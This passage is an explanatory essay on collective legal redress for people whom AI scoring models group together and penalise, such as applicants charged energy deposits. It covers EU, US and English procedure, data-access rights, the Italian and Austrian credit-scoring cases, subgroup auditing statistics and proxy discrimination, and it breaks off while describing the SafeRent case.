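# Collective redress for people harmed as members of groups an AI model has inferred

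## Groups made by models and why their members struggle to sue

Collective redress covers legal procedures that let many people with similar complaints seek a remedy in one case. The textbook examples involve groups that anyone can describe, such as people who bought the same faulty car or who live near the same polluting factory. Banks, insurers, employers and energy suppliers now create another kind of group when they use AI models to sort people by patterns in their data, then price, reject or flag them according to the result. Members of such a group may have nothing else in common, and they may never find out that they belong to it.

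A *cluster* here means a group of people whom a model treats alike because of patterns in their data. Some authors call this an "algorithmic group" or "inferred group". Statisticians also use "clustering" for one family of techniques, but here a cluster can come from any kind of model. The legal systems covered are the United States, the European Union and, briefly, England.

### How a model makes a cluster

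A company that wants to predict which new customers will leave bills unpaid starts with records of past customers. Each record lists the customer's features, such as postcode and type of car, and whether the customer paid. A training procedure searches the records for combinations of features associated with unpaid bills. The result is a formula, called the model, that turns a new applicant's features into a score, often an estimated probability of default. The company then picks a cut-off. The cluster is everyone who scores at or above it, and they all get the same treatment, such as a refusal, a higher price or a demand for a deposit.

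A company doesn't need to know why a pattern holds to use it. In *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022) describe Dutch insurers that charged more for car insurance when the customer's house number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. They write that the insurers had presumably found that such addresses were correlated with more accidents.

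A group defined by house number is easy to describe. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, distinguishes groups of that sort (her examples include dog owners and video gamers) from groups she calls incomprehensible, which are based on inputs such as mouse movements or the pixels of a picture, or have boundaries that nobody could put into words. Groups based on ordinary features can also be hard to describe. A score usually adds up many small contributions, so two applicants can cross the same cut-off for different reasons, one mostly because of her car and the other mostly because of his address.

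### The electricity deposit

The running example also comes from Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius. In their version, an electricity company looks at people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode area and were born between 1981 and 1987. Over five years, 5% of them disappeared owing the company an average of €1,000. The company therefore asks everyone who fits the pattern for a €1,000 deposit and their neighbours for €100.

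In the adapted version, a supplier receives 400,000 applications, and its model flags 12,000 of them (3%) on features such as car type. Only the flagged applicants must each pay a €1,000 deposit, which the supplier repays after two years without interest. The €1,000 comes from Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius; the other figures are invented.

Dutch News' *Privacy watchdog hands €2.7 m fine to credit score firm Experian* (2025) reports that people in the Netherlands had to pay a large deposit to switch energy provider because of credit scores from Experian, a company that collects data on people's finances and sells ratings of them.

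Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 3 luglio 2026* (2026), no. 484, a decision by Italy's data-protection authority on the energy supplier EstEnergy, describes a harsher Italian system that refused applicants outright for a bad score. EstEnergy's parent group first checked whether the applicant had unpaid energy bills with its own companies. Applicants who passed received a score from 0 to 100, which put them in one of eight classes, and the system automatically refused anyone in class 6 or above. One component of the score used age, address and birthplace as well as events such as protested bills, and another rated the area where the applicant lived. The system checked 1,003,657 people between the start of 2022 and March 2024.

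### Protected characteristics and proxies

Discrimination law forbids only certain kinds of unequal treatment on account of particular traits, such as race, sex or disability, which lawyers call *protected characteristics*. In much of European Union law the list of traits is closed. Wachter reviews decisions in which the Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, declined to add obesity and chronic sickness to the list in the employment directive, and concludes that it would be unrealistic to expect a better result for video gamers or dog owners. The same reasoning applies to people grouped by the car they drive.

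A company that never looks at race can still break the law by using a *proxy*, a neutral-looking feature or score that tracks a protected characteristic. Even if no one intends to discriminate, a neutral rule can be unlawful when it disadvantages a protected group more than others without adequate justification. American lawyers call this *disparate impact*, and European law calls it *indirect discrimination*.

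Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius illustrate this with two versions of their deposit example. In the first, 90% of the people who fit the pattern have dark skin, and 95% of the neighbours who pay the small deposit are white. The company does not know this, but its rule is still indirect discrimination unless the company can justify it. In the second, the pattern uses the same factors, but the people who fit it have the same mix of ethnicity, sex and age as the whole country, so discrimination law gives them no basis for a claim.

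They admit that the second version is far-fetched. It also contains a mistake, since people all born between 1981 and 1987 cannot have the age profile of a whole country. That is a good reason to leave birth years out of the running example. The mistake also shows how hard it is to invent a pattern with no link to a protected trait.

The two works disagree about how often real clusters are linked to a protected group. Wachter holds that such a link can rarely be shown in practice. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn that the two kinds of case overlap, because in many countries a rule that costs poor people more will also cost people with certain skin colours more. Both can be right. Weak correlations with protected traits are probably everywhere, but that doesn't mean many are strong enough to support a lawsuit, and a cluster with varied members can hide one that is. The running example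 leaves open which kind of cluster the 12,000 applicants form, because they would not know themselves.

A model's predictions about people can be wrong even when it groups them by something other than a protected trait. If 5% of a group default and everyone in it must pay a deposit, the 95% who do not default pay it too. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, notes that non-discrimination law does little to address predictions that are simply incorrect.

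### A cluster moves when the model does

A cluster lasts only as long as the scoring formula s and the cut-off t that produced it, whereas women or people over sixty remain a group whether or not a company updates its software. If the supplier retrains the model on newer records, s changes, and some applicants who were above the cut-off fall below it while others rise above it. If a manager lowers t, the cluster grows immediately.

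*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) measured how far one person's predicted risk shifts when developers retrain the same type of model on a resampled dataset. With 500 training cases, predictions for a person whose true risk was between 40% and 50% ranged over about 26 percentage points for a simple logistic regression and 49 points for a small neural network. With 5,000 cases, the ranges shrank to 8 and 15 points. An energy supplier has far more records, so its scores should be steadier. But defaults are rare, and for people with a true risk under 10%, the range was still 3 to 8 points with 5,000 cases, which is large when the typical risk is around 5%.

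Even without retraining, it can be unclear who belongs in the cluster, because developers can often build several models that do a task equally well yet disagree about individuals. Researchers call this multiplicity. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) cites estimates for COMPAS, a well-known dataset on whether criminal defendants reoffend. Among linear models, 44% of the people in the test data could get a different prediction from an equally suitable model. Such figures probably overstate the problem in an ordinary case. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the number of rival models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, and that the disagreement may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests. For the electricity supplier, this would mean that any sensible model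 would flag a stable core of applicants, while some near the cut-off would have to pay a deposit only because of the version in use that month.

### Members who do not know

The Italian case shows that a member may learn little even after asking. When refused applicants wrote to EstEnergy, it told them that checks had produced a risk profile and referred them to Cerved and Experian Italia, the two companies that had supplied the data. It did not disclose the score, although its parent group had the full record on file.

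The applicants then went to Experian Italia, which sent them only what its credit register contained, according to a companion decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 3 luglio 2026* (2026), no. 486. Some learned that they had loans in good order, and others that the register held nothing on them. But Experian had also scored people who were missing from the register, using a statistical model whose only input was their home address. An applicant could therefore receive a letter confirming that Experian had no record of them and have no way to discover that their address had counted against them.

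Between January 2022 and June 2024, Experian Italia received 561 requests on the matter from would-be customers of EstEnergy and its sister company Hera Comm. That is a tiny fraction of the million people checked, though most of them presumably got their contract and had no reason to write.

The authority acted on complaints from a few of these people. According to Help Consumatori's *Energia, Garante Privacy sanziona quattro società per violazioni della normativa privacy* (2026), the authority fined Hera Comm €5.8 million, EstEnergy €1.4 million, Cerved €400,000 and Experian Italia €120,000, and ordered the two suppliers to let people see their scores and understand how the system works. In a joint statement in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Hera*, the suppliers said they had already taken corrective steps and might challenge the decisions. None of the money from a regulator's fine goes to the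 people whom the company turned away, so somebody has to bring a claim for them to be compensated.

### Why nobody sues alone

A flagged applicant in the running example gets the €1,000 back, so the basic financial loss is two years' use of the money. If the money could have earned 4% simple interest a year, the loss is €1,000 × 0.04 × 2 = €80. An hour with a lawyer can easily cost more than that, and a case about a scoring model would also need an expert and access to the supplier's files. Some applicants will have lost more, for example because they had to borrow the deposit, but few will have lost enough to make suing alone worthwhile.

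Twelve thousand people with the same complaint could share those costs, and the law offers two main ways to do so. In a *class action*, the American form, a few named people sue for everyone in a defined class, once a court has agreed that the case can proceed that way. In a *representative action*, an organisation that is not itself a victim sues on behalf of the group. European Union law allows organisations approved by a member state, called qualified entities, to bring such actions on behalf of consumers.

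Either kind of case can be *opt-in*, covering only people who sign up, or *opt-out*, covering everyone in the group except those who leave. The choice can be decisive for a cluster, because people who do not know that a model flagged them will not sign up to a claim about it. The European directive on representative actions lets member states choose between the two for their own residents but requires opt-in for people who live elsewhere.

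### Three questions for any group claim

In any country and under any procedure, a group claim has to establish who is in the group, what wrong its members share, and who may represent them.

Claimants can normally prove membership with evidence they gather themselves, such as receipts or employment contracts. The applicants in the deposit case know that they paid, but only the supplier's records contain a complete list of the 12,000, with their scores and the model version behind each score. Such records are also kept only for a limited time. Experian Italia cut the storage time for its scoring exchanges from twelve months to eight when its disks filled up, and went back to twelve only in 2025.

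The shared wrong is harder to show, because asking for a deposit is not in itself unlawful and the supplier can point to real debts. If the cluster is a proxy for ethnicity, the members can claim discrimination. Otherwise they need another breach of the law or one of the theories on which the cluster itself deserves protection. The wrong they choose also affects how much their claims have in common. A claim that the supplier misjudged them differs from person to person, and it is false for the 5% who would have defaulted. A claim that the supplier scored them in secret is the same for all 12,000, but it may be worth less to each of them.

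A cluster has no leaders to speak for it. Organised groups such as associations and minorities can often find a representative and show a court that they have one, according to a post on the blog Transformative Private Law about redress for groups that AI systems infer. An American class action needs at least one member with *standing*, the right to bring the claim, which in the federal courts requires a concrete injury. In Europe an approved organisation can sue without waiting for a member to come forward, but the directive protects consumers. It therefore covers a household that buys electricity but, as the post points out, not workers, students or welfare claimants whom a similar model has scored, even where the harm works in the same way.

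Hakkarainen (2021), in *Naming something collective does not make it so*, argues that algorithms create collectives the law does not yet recognise, that existing class and representative actions are insufficient against discrimination of any kind, and that collective protection should come earlier, through oversight before the harm occurs. Such oversight might have stopped the supplier from using its model, but it would not get €80 to anyone who has already paid the deposit.

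## Finding the cluster and showing who was in it

Before the flagged applicants can recover any money, somebody has to notice that a model singled them out and then establish who they were. Ordinary complaints are a poor way to find this out. In 2025 the Austrian parliament asked about complaints over opaque or faulty credit ratings, and the social ministry replied that it received only isolated complaints about credit databases (Sozialministerium, 2025). An applicant who has to pay a deposit sees only one letter, so to find the pattern someone has to compare many letters, obtain the supplier's records or test the system.

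### What one applicant can ask for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives every *data subject*, an identified or identifiable person whose personal data a company processes, the right to a copy of those data. An applicant in the running example could use this right to ask the supplier for her score, the date of the check and the name of any agency that supplied data. As the Italian cases showed, a company may leave the score out of the copy.

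For automated decisions, the GDPR also requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this requirement in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, case C-203/22. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), describes how a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had automatically assessed the customer's credit standing as too low. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation full enough to understand and challenge the decision. IDPC, Malta's data-protection authority, notes in its summary that the explanation must let people see which of their data the company used.

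CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the company does not have to hand over its algorithm. If it claims that the details are a trade secret, it must still give them to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. A regional court in Bavaria was stricter. In LG Bayreuth (2025), it required a credit agency to explain which inputs affected a score, how, and with what weight, and held that trade secrecy was no defence. This is a first-instance decision, so other courts may not follow it.

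The list of inputs is the most useful part for identifying a cluster. If fifty people who paid a deposit each learn that their type of car counted against them, they can start to describe the group without seeing the formula.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second right to an explanation. According to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the company that uses the system must provide the explanation even when a human took part in the decision, whereas the GDPR rule applies only to fully automated decisions. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. These include systems that evaluate creditworthiness, so a deposit model would probably be covered.

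It is less clear when the right takes effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept 2 August 2026 as the general start date but postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside those sections, so under the amended wording, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, it has applied since August 2026. But the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk was postponed, so a supplier could argue that there is no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. An applicant could answer that the list in Annex III already exists. Until a court settles the point, the GDPR right is safer to rely on.

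Both rights are individual, so the applicant can use them to learn about her own score but not to obtain the names or scores of the other 11,999 people.

### Pooling the answers: the CRIF project

Many people can make the same request and compare what they get. The data-protection organisation noyb ran one such project in Austria, studying CRIF, a credit agency that gives people scores between 250 and 700. In *CRIF has a ‘score’ for almost everyone in Austria* (2025), noyb invited residents to make a "data donation" and told them that a class action might follow. According to noyb, CRIF has payment records for only about 10% of the population and mostly scores everyone else on age, sex and address.

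noyb then sent CRIF access requests in the participants' names. CRIF told its customers in a letter that it had answered them on 26 August 2025. A month later noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025) reported the first results. The 2,440 participants had received records of more than 40,000 queries about them, in which CRIF had passed on more than 28,000 scores.

Women scored 547 on average and men 522. The average was 523 in Vienna, 519 in Graz, 513 in Linz and 530 in the rest of Austria. Scores rose by about 2.6 points per year of age, so a 65-year-old would score about 100 points more on average than a 25-year-old.

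The page is inconsistent about which factor matters most. Its text gives age the greatest influence, but it also quotes noyb's chairman, Max Schrems, as saying that the score depends mainly on address and that age and sex matter little. The published averages can't settle this because each covers only one factor. For example, older people may live at addresses that CRIF rates more highly, so differences by age may partly reflect address. City averages also hide most of the effect of address, since scores differ a good deal within each city. Earlier, noyb had reported that a different address could change the same person's score by 150 points. To separate the factors, an analyst would have to estimate their effects together, using street-level addresses.

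The averages also suggest that women supplied less than a third of the scores. None of the four areas averages more than 530, so the average of all the scores can't be higher than that. Since women average 547 and men 522, women can have supplied at most (530 − 522) / (547 − 522) = 32% of the scores, assuming that both comparisons use the same ones. The participants were volunteers, not a random sample of Austrians, and people who have been refused a contract or who care about privacy are more likely to volunteer. The 28,000 scores come to about 11 or 12 per person, and someone whom companies checked often counts more heavily in the averages than someone they checked once.

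noyb has a stake in the outcome too. It sued CRIF in June 2026 and announced a damages action, as News.at's *Datenschützer von Noyb klagen Kreditauskunftei CRIF* (2026) reported. That is no reason to doubt the raw numbers, which came from CRIF's own records, but it is a reason to look closely at how noyb interprets them.

noyb also wants to show that the scores are unreliable. noyb's *Privacy Policy* for the project names Bremen University of Applied Sciences as the evaluator, and says that participants may choose whether to state their sex, income and assets. In January 2026 noyb's *CRIF case shows* (2026) described the evaluation as almost complete and said that the score appeared to have little to do with a person's finances. CRIF's letter calls the method scientifically grounded, without giving figures. Even a finished comparison with income would leave room for argument, because the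 score is meant to predict whether people pay their bills, and plenty of people on low incomes always do. A fairer test would compare the scores with later defaults, which a volunteer survey of this size would rarely capture.

The same exercise in the running example would yield few members. The model flags 3% of applicants, so 2,400 applicants drawn at random would include about 2,400 × 0.03 = 72 flagged people, though the number could easily be 60 or 85 by chance. That is enough to find the cluster, but it is only 0.6% of the 12,000 members. Real volunteers would probably include more, since people asked for €1,000 have a good reason to sign up. Members would then be easier to find, but the sample couldn't show what share of all applicants the model flagged.

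### Court-ordered disclosure in the United States

An American claimant can see much more of the company's files, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other during a stage of the lawsuit called discovery. The deposit claimants would ask for every applicant's score, the history of the cut-off, a saved copy of each version of the model and the data used to train it. Those records would cover all 400,000 applicants, including those who have never heard of the case.

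Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, examined 15 American enforcement actions, including class actions, individual lawsuits and cases brought by regulators. They report that companies often supply incomplete or inconsistent information, sometimes because they documented their systems badly and sometimes on purpose. They relied largely on complaints and settlements, which can't show how common each cause is.

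Claimants must also reach discovery first, which requires a complaint with enough facts to make the claim plausible. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that this is the main obstacle in discrimination cases about algorithms. People often do not know that an algorithm decided their application, and those who do know see only their own result, so cases start with little evidence. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday over its screening of job applicants, had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform without success. Some rejections came outside business hours, one less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application.

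Public records sometimes supply the missing evidence. Chien and colleagues note that mortgage applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023 could cite a regulator's research on racial disparities because a federal law requires mortgage lenders to report their lending data. These records help only if their designers thought to include the relevant trait, so a table of loans by race would not reveal a cluster based on car type.

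### Testing from outside

Outsiders can also test a system by sending it made-up applications. For the deposit model, a researcher would submit pairs of applications that differ in one feature, such as the type of car, and record which ones led to a demand for a deposit. If two applications that differ only in the type of car get different results, the type of car affects the decision.

Kim and Eisler regard this as a great advantage over cases about human decisions, because a manager's mood may change between two readings of the same application. They also cite Sandvig v. Barr, a 2020 ruling in which a federal court in Washington found that creating fictitious profiles for such audits did not breach the American computer-fraud statute merely because it broke a website's terms of service. The ruling does not protect testers against other claims or settle the question under European law.

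Invented people are useful for testing only if the system will score them. According to noyb, CRIF scores even people it can't find in its database, using only the details in the request, and the database contains entries for Peter Pan and Jesus Christ. A supplier that checks identity documents would be harder to test this way.

In a group claim, outside tests show how the system treats a kind of applicant, but they do not identify any real person who paid a deposit. They also measure only the version in use on the day of the test. Kim and Eisler's point that outputs are reproducible holds for a fixed model, but if a supplier has retrained its model since the deposits were paid, it may truthfully say that the test concerns a different one.

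### Searching for a badly treated subgroup

With enough records, an analyst can look for the cluster directly. The analyst lists candidate subgroups, such as drivers of one type of car in one region, and compares the share the model flagged in each with the 3% flagged in the whole population. The analyst then calculates, for each subgroup, the probability that chance alone would produce a share at least that high. If that probability is below a chosen level, usually 5%, the subgroup counts as a finding.

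Suppose that 200 of the 2,400 volunteers drive a certain type of car, and the model flagged 20 of them instead of the expected 6. If their true rate of being flagged were 3%, 20 or more flags would occur by chance about three times in a million. In a subgroup of 40 people, 4 flags would also be a rate of 10%, but 4 or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Both results are significant at the 5% level, but the second is weak evidence.

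When nothing is wrong, a test at the 5% level still gives a false alarm about once in 20 tries, so an analyst who tests 1,000 subgroups should expect about 50 false alarms. She can easily reach that number without noticing, because 45 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, taken two at a time, already give 990 combinations. If she reports only the most striking subgroup without saying how many she tested, she may be presenting a chance result to the court, and the supplier's expert will certainly ask for the number.

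One remedy is a stricter threshold for each test. Dividing 5% by the number of tests gives 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole search at or below 5%. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. The car subgroup passes easily, at three in a million. The subgroup of 40 fails. It would need at least 8 flagged members to pass, which is nearly seven times the normal rate. With this correction, the search can miss small groups that are treated much worse than average.

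The other solution is to split the data at random into halves. The analyst searches the first half freely, writes down the best candidates, say ten, and tests only those on the second half, at a threshold of 0.05 / 10 = 0.005 each. Because the second half was not used to choose the candidates, a pattern that arose by luck in the first half will usually not appear in the second. About 100 of the drivers would fall in the second half, with about 10 of them flagged, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. The drawback is that each half has only about 36 flagged volunteers.

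Computer scientists arrived at this kind of search while studying fairness. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu described a classifier that treats the races equally and the sexes equally, but favours only black men and white women and always rejects black women and white men. They proposed checking a very large collection of subgroups defined by combinations of traits, and proved that in the worst case this is as hard as a difficult general problem in machine learning. In practice auditors use shortcuts that may miss a subgroup. In *Multicalibration* (2018), Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum asked instead that predictions be right on average for every group that a chosen family of simple rules can pick out. These groups need not involve a protected characteristic, so they are closer to the clusters discussed here.

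A later paper, *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023), addresses false alarms by treating the whole audit as one large multiple-testing problem. It repeatedly resamples the data to set error limits that hold for all the subgroups at once. Because the subgroups overlap, this can miss fewer real disparities than the plain division by 1,000. But claimants have trouble getting the data they need. Chien and colleagues point out that fairness methods typically assume access to the complete training data, while people investigating a company usually have only fragments of it.

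Finding a subgroup that passes all these checks does not prove a legal wrong. Drivers of that car may in fact default more often, and the supplier will say so. Claimants can use the finding to work out whom to write to and what to ask for in disclosure.

### Why the logged score is the best proof

Whether a particular driver was in the cluster depends on the formula and cut-off in force on the day the supplier checked her, so evidence that drivers of a certain car fare badly does not prove that she was in it. A single log entry recording her score, the cut-off, the model version and the date is enough to show whether she was, and the supplier would struggle to dispute its own record.

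Reconstructing the cluster from its features is much less reliable. The claimants rarely know the formula, and people move house and sell cars, so the supplier's current file may not match the data the model used. Even a good description of the cluster can pick out many non-members if the cluster is a small share of applicants. Suppose the claimants' description fits 90% of the flagged applicants and only 2% of the others. It would include 10,800 of the 12,000 members, along with 7,760 of the 388,000 people the model never flagged. More than four in ten of the people on the resulting list would have no claim.

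A class defined by a logged score can also be easier to contact than one defined by a protected characteristic. Chien and colleagues describe a case over insurance premiums, settled in 2007, in which Allstate could not notify class members individually because it kept no information on its policyholders' race. An energy supplier with a scoring log has a list of the cluster's members and their addresses.

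The score alone may not prove the harm. An employee could have waived the deposit, and according to noyb, CRIF denies that its scores are decisive for the companies that buy them. The log therefore needs to be matched with a record of what happened next, such as the demand for the deposit.

### Missing logs and retrained models

If the scoring log no longer exists, the best substitute is a record of what happened to each applicant after scoring. In the running example, only flagged applicants paid €1,000, so the supplier's accounts show who was flagged even without the scores, and the members' bank statements can confirm it. Applicants who were refused outright, as in the Italian cases, made no such payment. They might instead ask the credit agency, which may have kept a record of the query and the score it sent. The CRIF volunteers obtained their scores this way.

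Companies may delete the records before applicants look for them. Experian Italia kept its scoring exchanges for at most twelve months, so an applicant who started asking questions when she got her deposit back, after 24 months in the example, would be a year too late. European applicants can ask a company to keep their own data if they need them for a legal claim, but they have to ask before it deletes them. In the United States, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once it can foresee a lawsuit. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, the court may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable. From December 2027 the AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but that minimum would be too short to help the applicant in the example.

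Retraining creates a different problem, because a new score may not show how someone was rated when an old decision was made. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, changed its scoring method on 17 March 2026 (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). In the following weeks vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, found cases where scores had dropped, some sharply, although the people concerned had not visibly changed their behaviour. These people had sought advice, so the cases do not show how common the drops were. A customer refused in February who asks for her current score in April will get a rating from the new model, so she should ask for the score the agency sent on the date of the refusal.

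If nobody kept that score, an expert can try to reconstruct it. If she has a saved copy of the old model and the original applications, she can simply run the applications through the model again and compare each score with the cut-off used at the time. If she has only the training code and data, she has to train a replacement. Small changes in training can move a person's predicted risk by several percentage points, so it is better to train many replacements and count how often each applicant scores above the cut-off. Applicants flagged by nearly every replacement are very likely members, while those flagged by about half need other evidence. The expert can check the reconstruction against people who can prove that they paid the deposit. A good reconstruction should flag almost all of them and very few applicants who paid nothing.

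Chien and colleagues say researchers still need to develop methods for reconstructing old model versions from code fragments and deployment logs. A claim that depends on a rebuilt model is therefore likely to lead to a dispute between experts over whether people near the cut-off were in the cluster. Claimants who can show a logged score or a deposit receipt avoid that dispute.

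## Testing whether the cluster stands in for a protected group

Once claimants have a list of the people a model flagged, they need to identify a legal wrong that those people share. Discrimination is the best-tested option, but even when the cluster is linked to a protected characteristic, a discrimination claim may help only some of its members.

### When a feature is a proxy

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination more narrowly than most writers. They count a neutral practice with a disparate impact only if the practice is useful to the company at least partly because of its link with the protected group.

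Prince and Schwarcz give the example of a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that wants to give African Americans better access to tests for BRCA variants, inherited gene changes that raise the risk of certain cancers. The model uses membership because members are more likely to carry the variants, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. Most of the people charged more may also be African American, but Prince and Schwarcz would not call membership a proxy for race, because race is not what makes it predictive.

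An analyst can test whether a cluster stands in for a protected group by holding the protected trait constant. If the insurer's model included each applicant's genetic risk, membership of the Facebook group would probably stop predicting claims. Adding race instead would not change how well membership predicts them.

The same check works for the electricity deposit. Suppose 5% of customers default in one district, where three quarters of residents belong to an ethnic minority, and 3% default in another, where one quarter do. If minority customers default at 6% in both districts, perhaps because they have lower incomes, and everyone else defaults at 2%, then postcode is a pure proxy: it helps predict default only because it indicates who is likely to belong to the minority. If both ethnic groups default at 5% in the first district and 3% in the second, postcode helps predict default even when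 the supplier knows a customer's ethnicity. A deposit based on postcode would burden the minority more in either case, but only the pure proxy meets Prince and Schwarcz's definition.

Deleting the postcode may not help much. Prince and Schwarcz argue that a model will almost inevitably reconstruct a forbidden trait if the trait has predictive value that the permitted data can't capture more directly. Without the postcode, it will use a slightly weaker substitute, such as the films people stream or the hair products they buy. But if a supplier has good data on income and past bills, ethnicity might add nothing to its predictions, and training would then not push the model to reconstruct it.

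### The steps of a disparate-impact case

Claimants do not have to prove proxy discrimination in this narrow sense. In the United States they can rely on disparate impact, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1971 in Griggs v. Duke Power. The employer in that case required diplomas and general tests. Congress later wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

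The claimant first identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that causes less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. Housing cases follow a similar pattern. Under European indirect discrimination law, a company must show that its rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, so the justification includes considering alternatives.

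Kim and Eisler point out that a model makes the first step easier. A formula that scores every applicant is plainly a single practice, whereas the separate judgments of thousands of managers are hard to describe as one.

### Measuring the disparity

Suppose that a protected group makes up 20% of the electricity supplier's 400,000 applicants but 26% of the 12,000 people in the cluster.

| | Protected group | Everyone else | Ratio |
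|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 80,000 | 320,000 | |
| Asked for a deposit | 3,120 | 8,880 | |
| Share asked for a deposit | 3.9% | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| Share who escaped it | 96.1% | 97.2% | 0.99 |

Members of the protected group are 1.4 times as likely as everyone else to pay a deposit. If the supplier had flagged them at the same rate, it would have asked 2,220 of them for a deposit instead of 3,120, so the disparity accounts for 900 deposits.

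The supplier would prefer the last row of the table. Under the four-fifths rule, from American employment guidelines issued in 1978, a group's rate of favourable outcomes is suspiciously low if it is less than 80% of the other group's rate. Here the ratio is 99%. The model would fail the test only if it flagged more than 22% of the protected group, eight times the rate for everyone else. The rule was designed for hiring and promotion, where the event of interest is being selected, and it will miss almost any harm that affects only a few people in a hundred.

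Chien and colleagues note that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency behind the rule, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". They report that courts generally also ask whether a disparity is statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. The supplier's gap of 1.1 percentage points is about 17 standard errors, which rules out chance. But with 400,000 applicants even a trivial gap would be statistically significant, so the argument would be about whether 900 deposits and a ratio of 1.4 are enough to matter in practice.

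European courts have no four-fifths rule, but the choice of rate matters there too. In Seymour-Smith, a 1999 case about a British rule on unfair dismissal, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition for protection, and the Court of Justice thought the difference did not look considerable on its face. A supplier would cite that comparison to defend a gap between 96.1% and 97.2%. The claimants would do better to compare the proportions of people who bear the burden.

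A random sample of 2,400 applicants would be too small to prove a moderate disparity. On average, it would include about 19 flagged people in the protected group and 53 outside it. Even if the model treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five. Proving the disparity therefore takes the supplier's full records.

Even the full records may not show anyone's ethnicity. Investigators can estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname and address with census data to give the probability that the person belongs to each ethnic group. Chien and colleagues note that the Justice Department's settlement with Meta over housing advertisements provides for a version of this method.

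Estimates like these usually understate the disparity. Suppose the method labels 70% of the protected group correctly and wrongly includes 7.5% of everyone else. If its mistakes are unrelated to the deposits, the labelled group's rate is 3.6% against 2.9% for the rest, and the ratio falls from 1.4 to 1.25. But the supplier's model may also use address, which would link the mistakes to the deposits and could make the estimate exaggerate the disparity. An expert can check this on a sample of applicants who state their own ethnicity.

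### Can the supplier justify the score?

Prince and Schwarcz think that current disparate-impact law cannot police proxy discrimination by AI. A company can easily show business necessity, because a proxy by definition helps the model predict something the company legitimately wants to know. They also see no obvious way for a claimant to offer a less discriminatory alternative, since the model is already so good at its task.

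Kim and Eisler disagree on both points. They argue that a company must explain why it needs these features with these weights, and will struggle to do so if it can't interpret its own model. This seems too optimistic, because the electricity supplier could show that flagged customers default more often than others without explaining the model.

The argument that a less discriminatory model of similar accuracy will often exist, which is based on research on model multiplicity, is more persuasive. An expert can remove a feature from a model, retrain it and measure the difference, which nobody can do with a manager's judgment.

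In an invented example for the deposit model, the claimants' expert trains a version without the applicant's address and sets the cut-off so that it still flags 12,000 people. It flags 2,640 members of the protected group instead of 3,120, and the ratio drops from 1.4 to 1.13. Some disparity remains because other features partly replace the address, as Prince and Schwarcz would predict. The original model flagged 600 customers who later defaulted, and the new one flags 588. At €1,000 each, the 12 it misses cost the supplier €12,000, and that small difference could easily reverse with the next year's applicants.

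The expert can make this comparison because the supplier gave everyone a contract and later saw who paid. A company that refuses applicants, as the Italian suppliers did, never learns whether they would have paid, so claimants suing it would find it harder to show that an alternative works.

Claimants can also challenge the deposit itself. The supplier collects €12 million from the cluster to protect itself against about €600,000 in unpaid bills. Some excess is unavoidable because the supplier can't know in advance which 600 customers will default. But it could let people pay in instalments or offer a prepayment meter.

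*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law-review article, would leave claimants the burden of proposing an alternative model, provided they get the data to test with. Without that data, they would have to name a better model without having seen the one they are challenging. The article also suggests that lawmakers could gradually set caps on how strongly a variable may act as a proxy.

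### Louis v. SafeRent

The best-known American settlement over a scoring product involved SafeRent Solutions, which sold landlords a score for each rental applicant. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021. She paid part of her rent with a housing voucher, a public subsidy for low-income tenants. The management company turned her down because of her score, although she had references showing she had paid her rent on time for 16 years.

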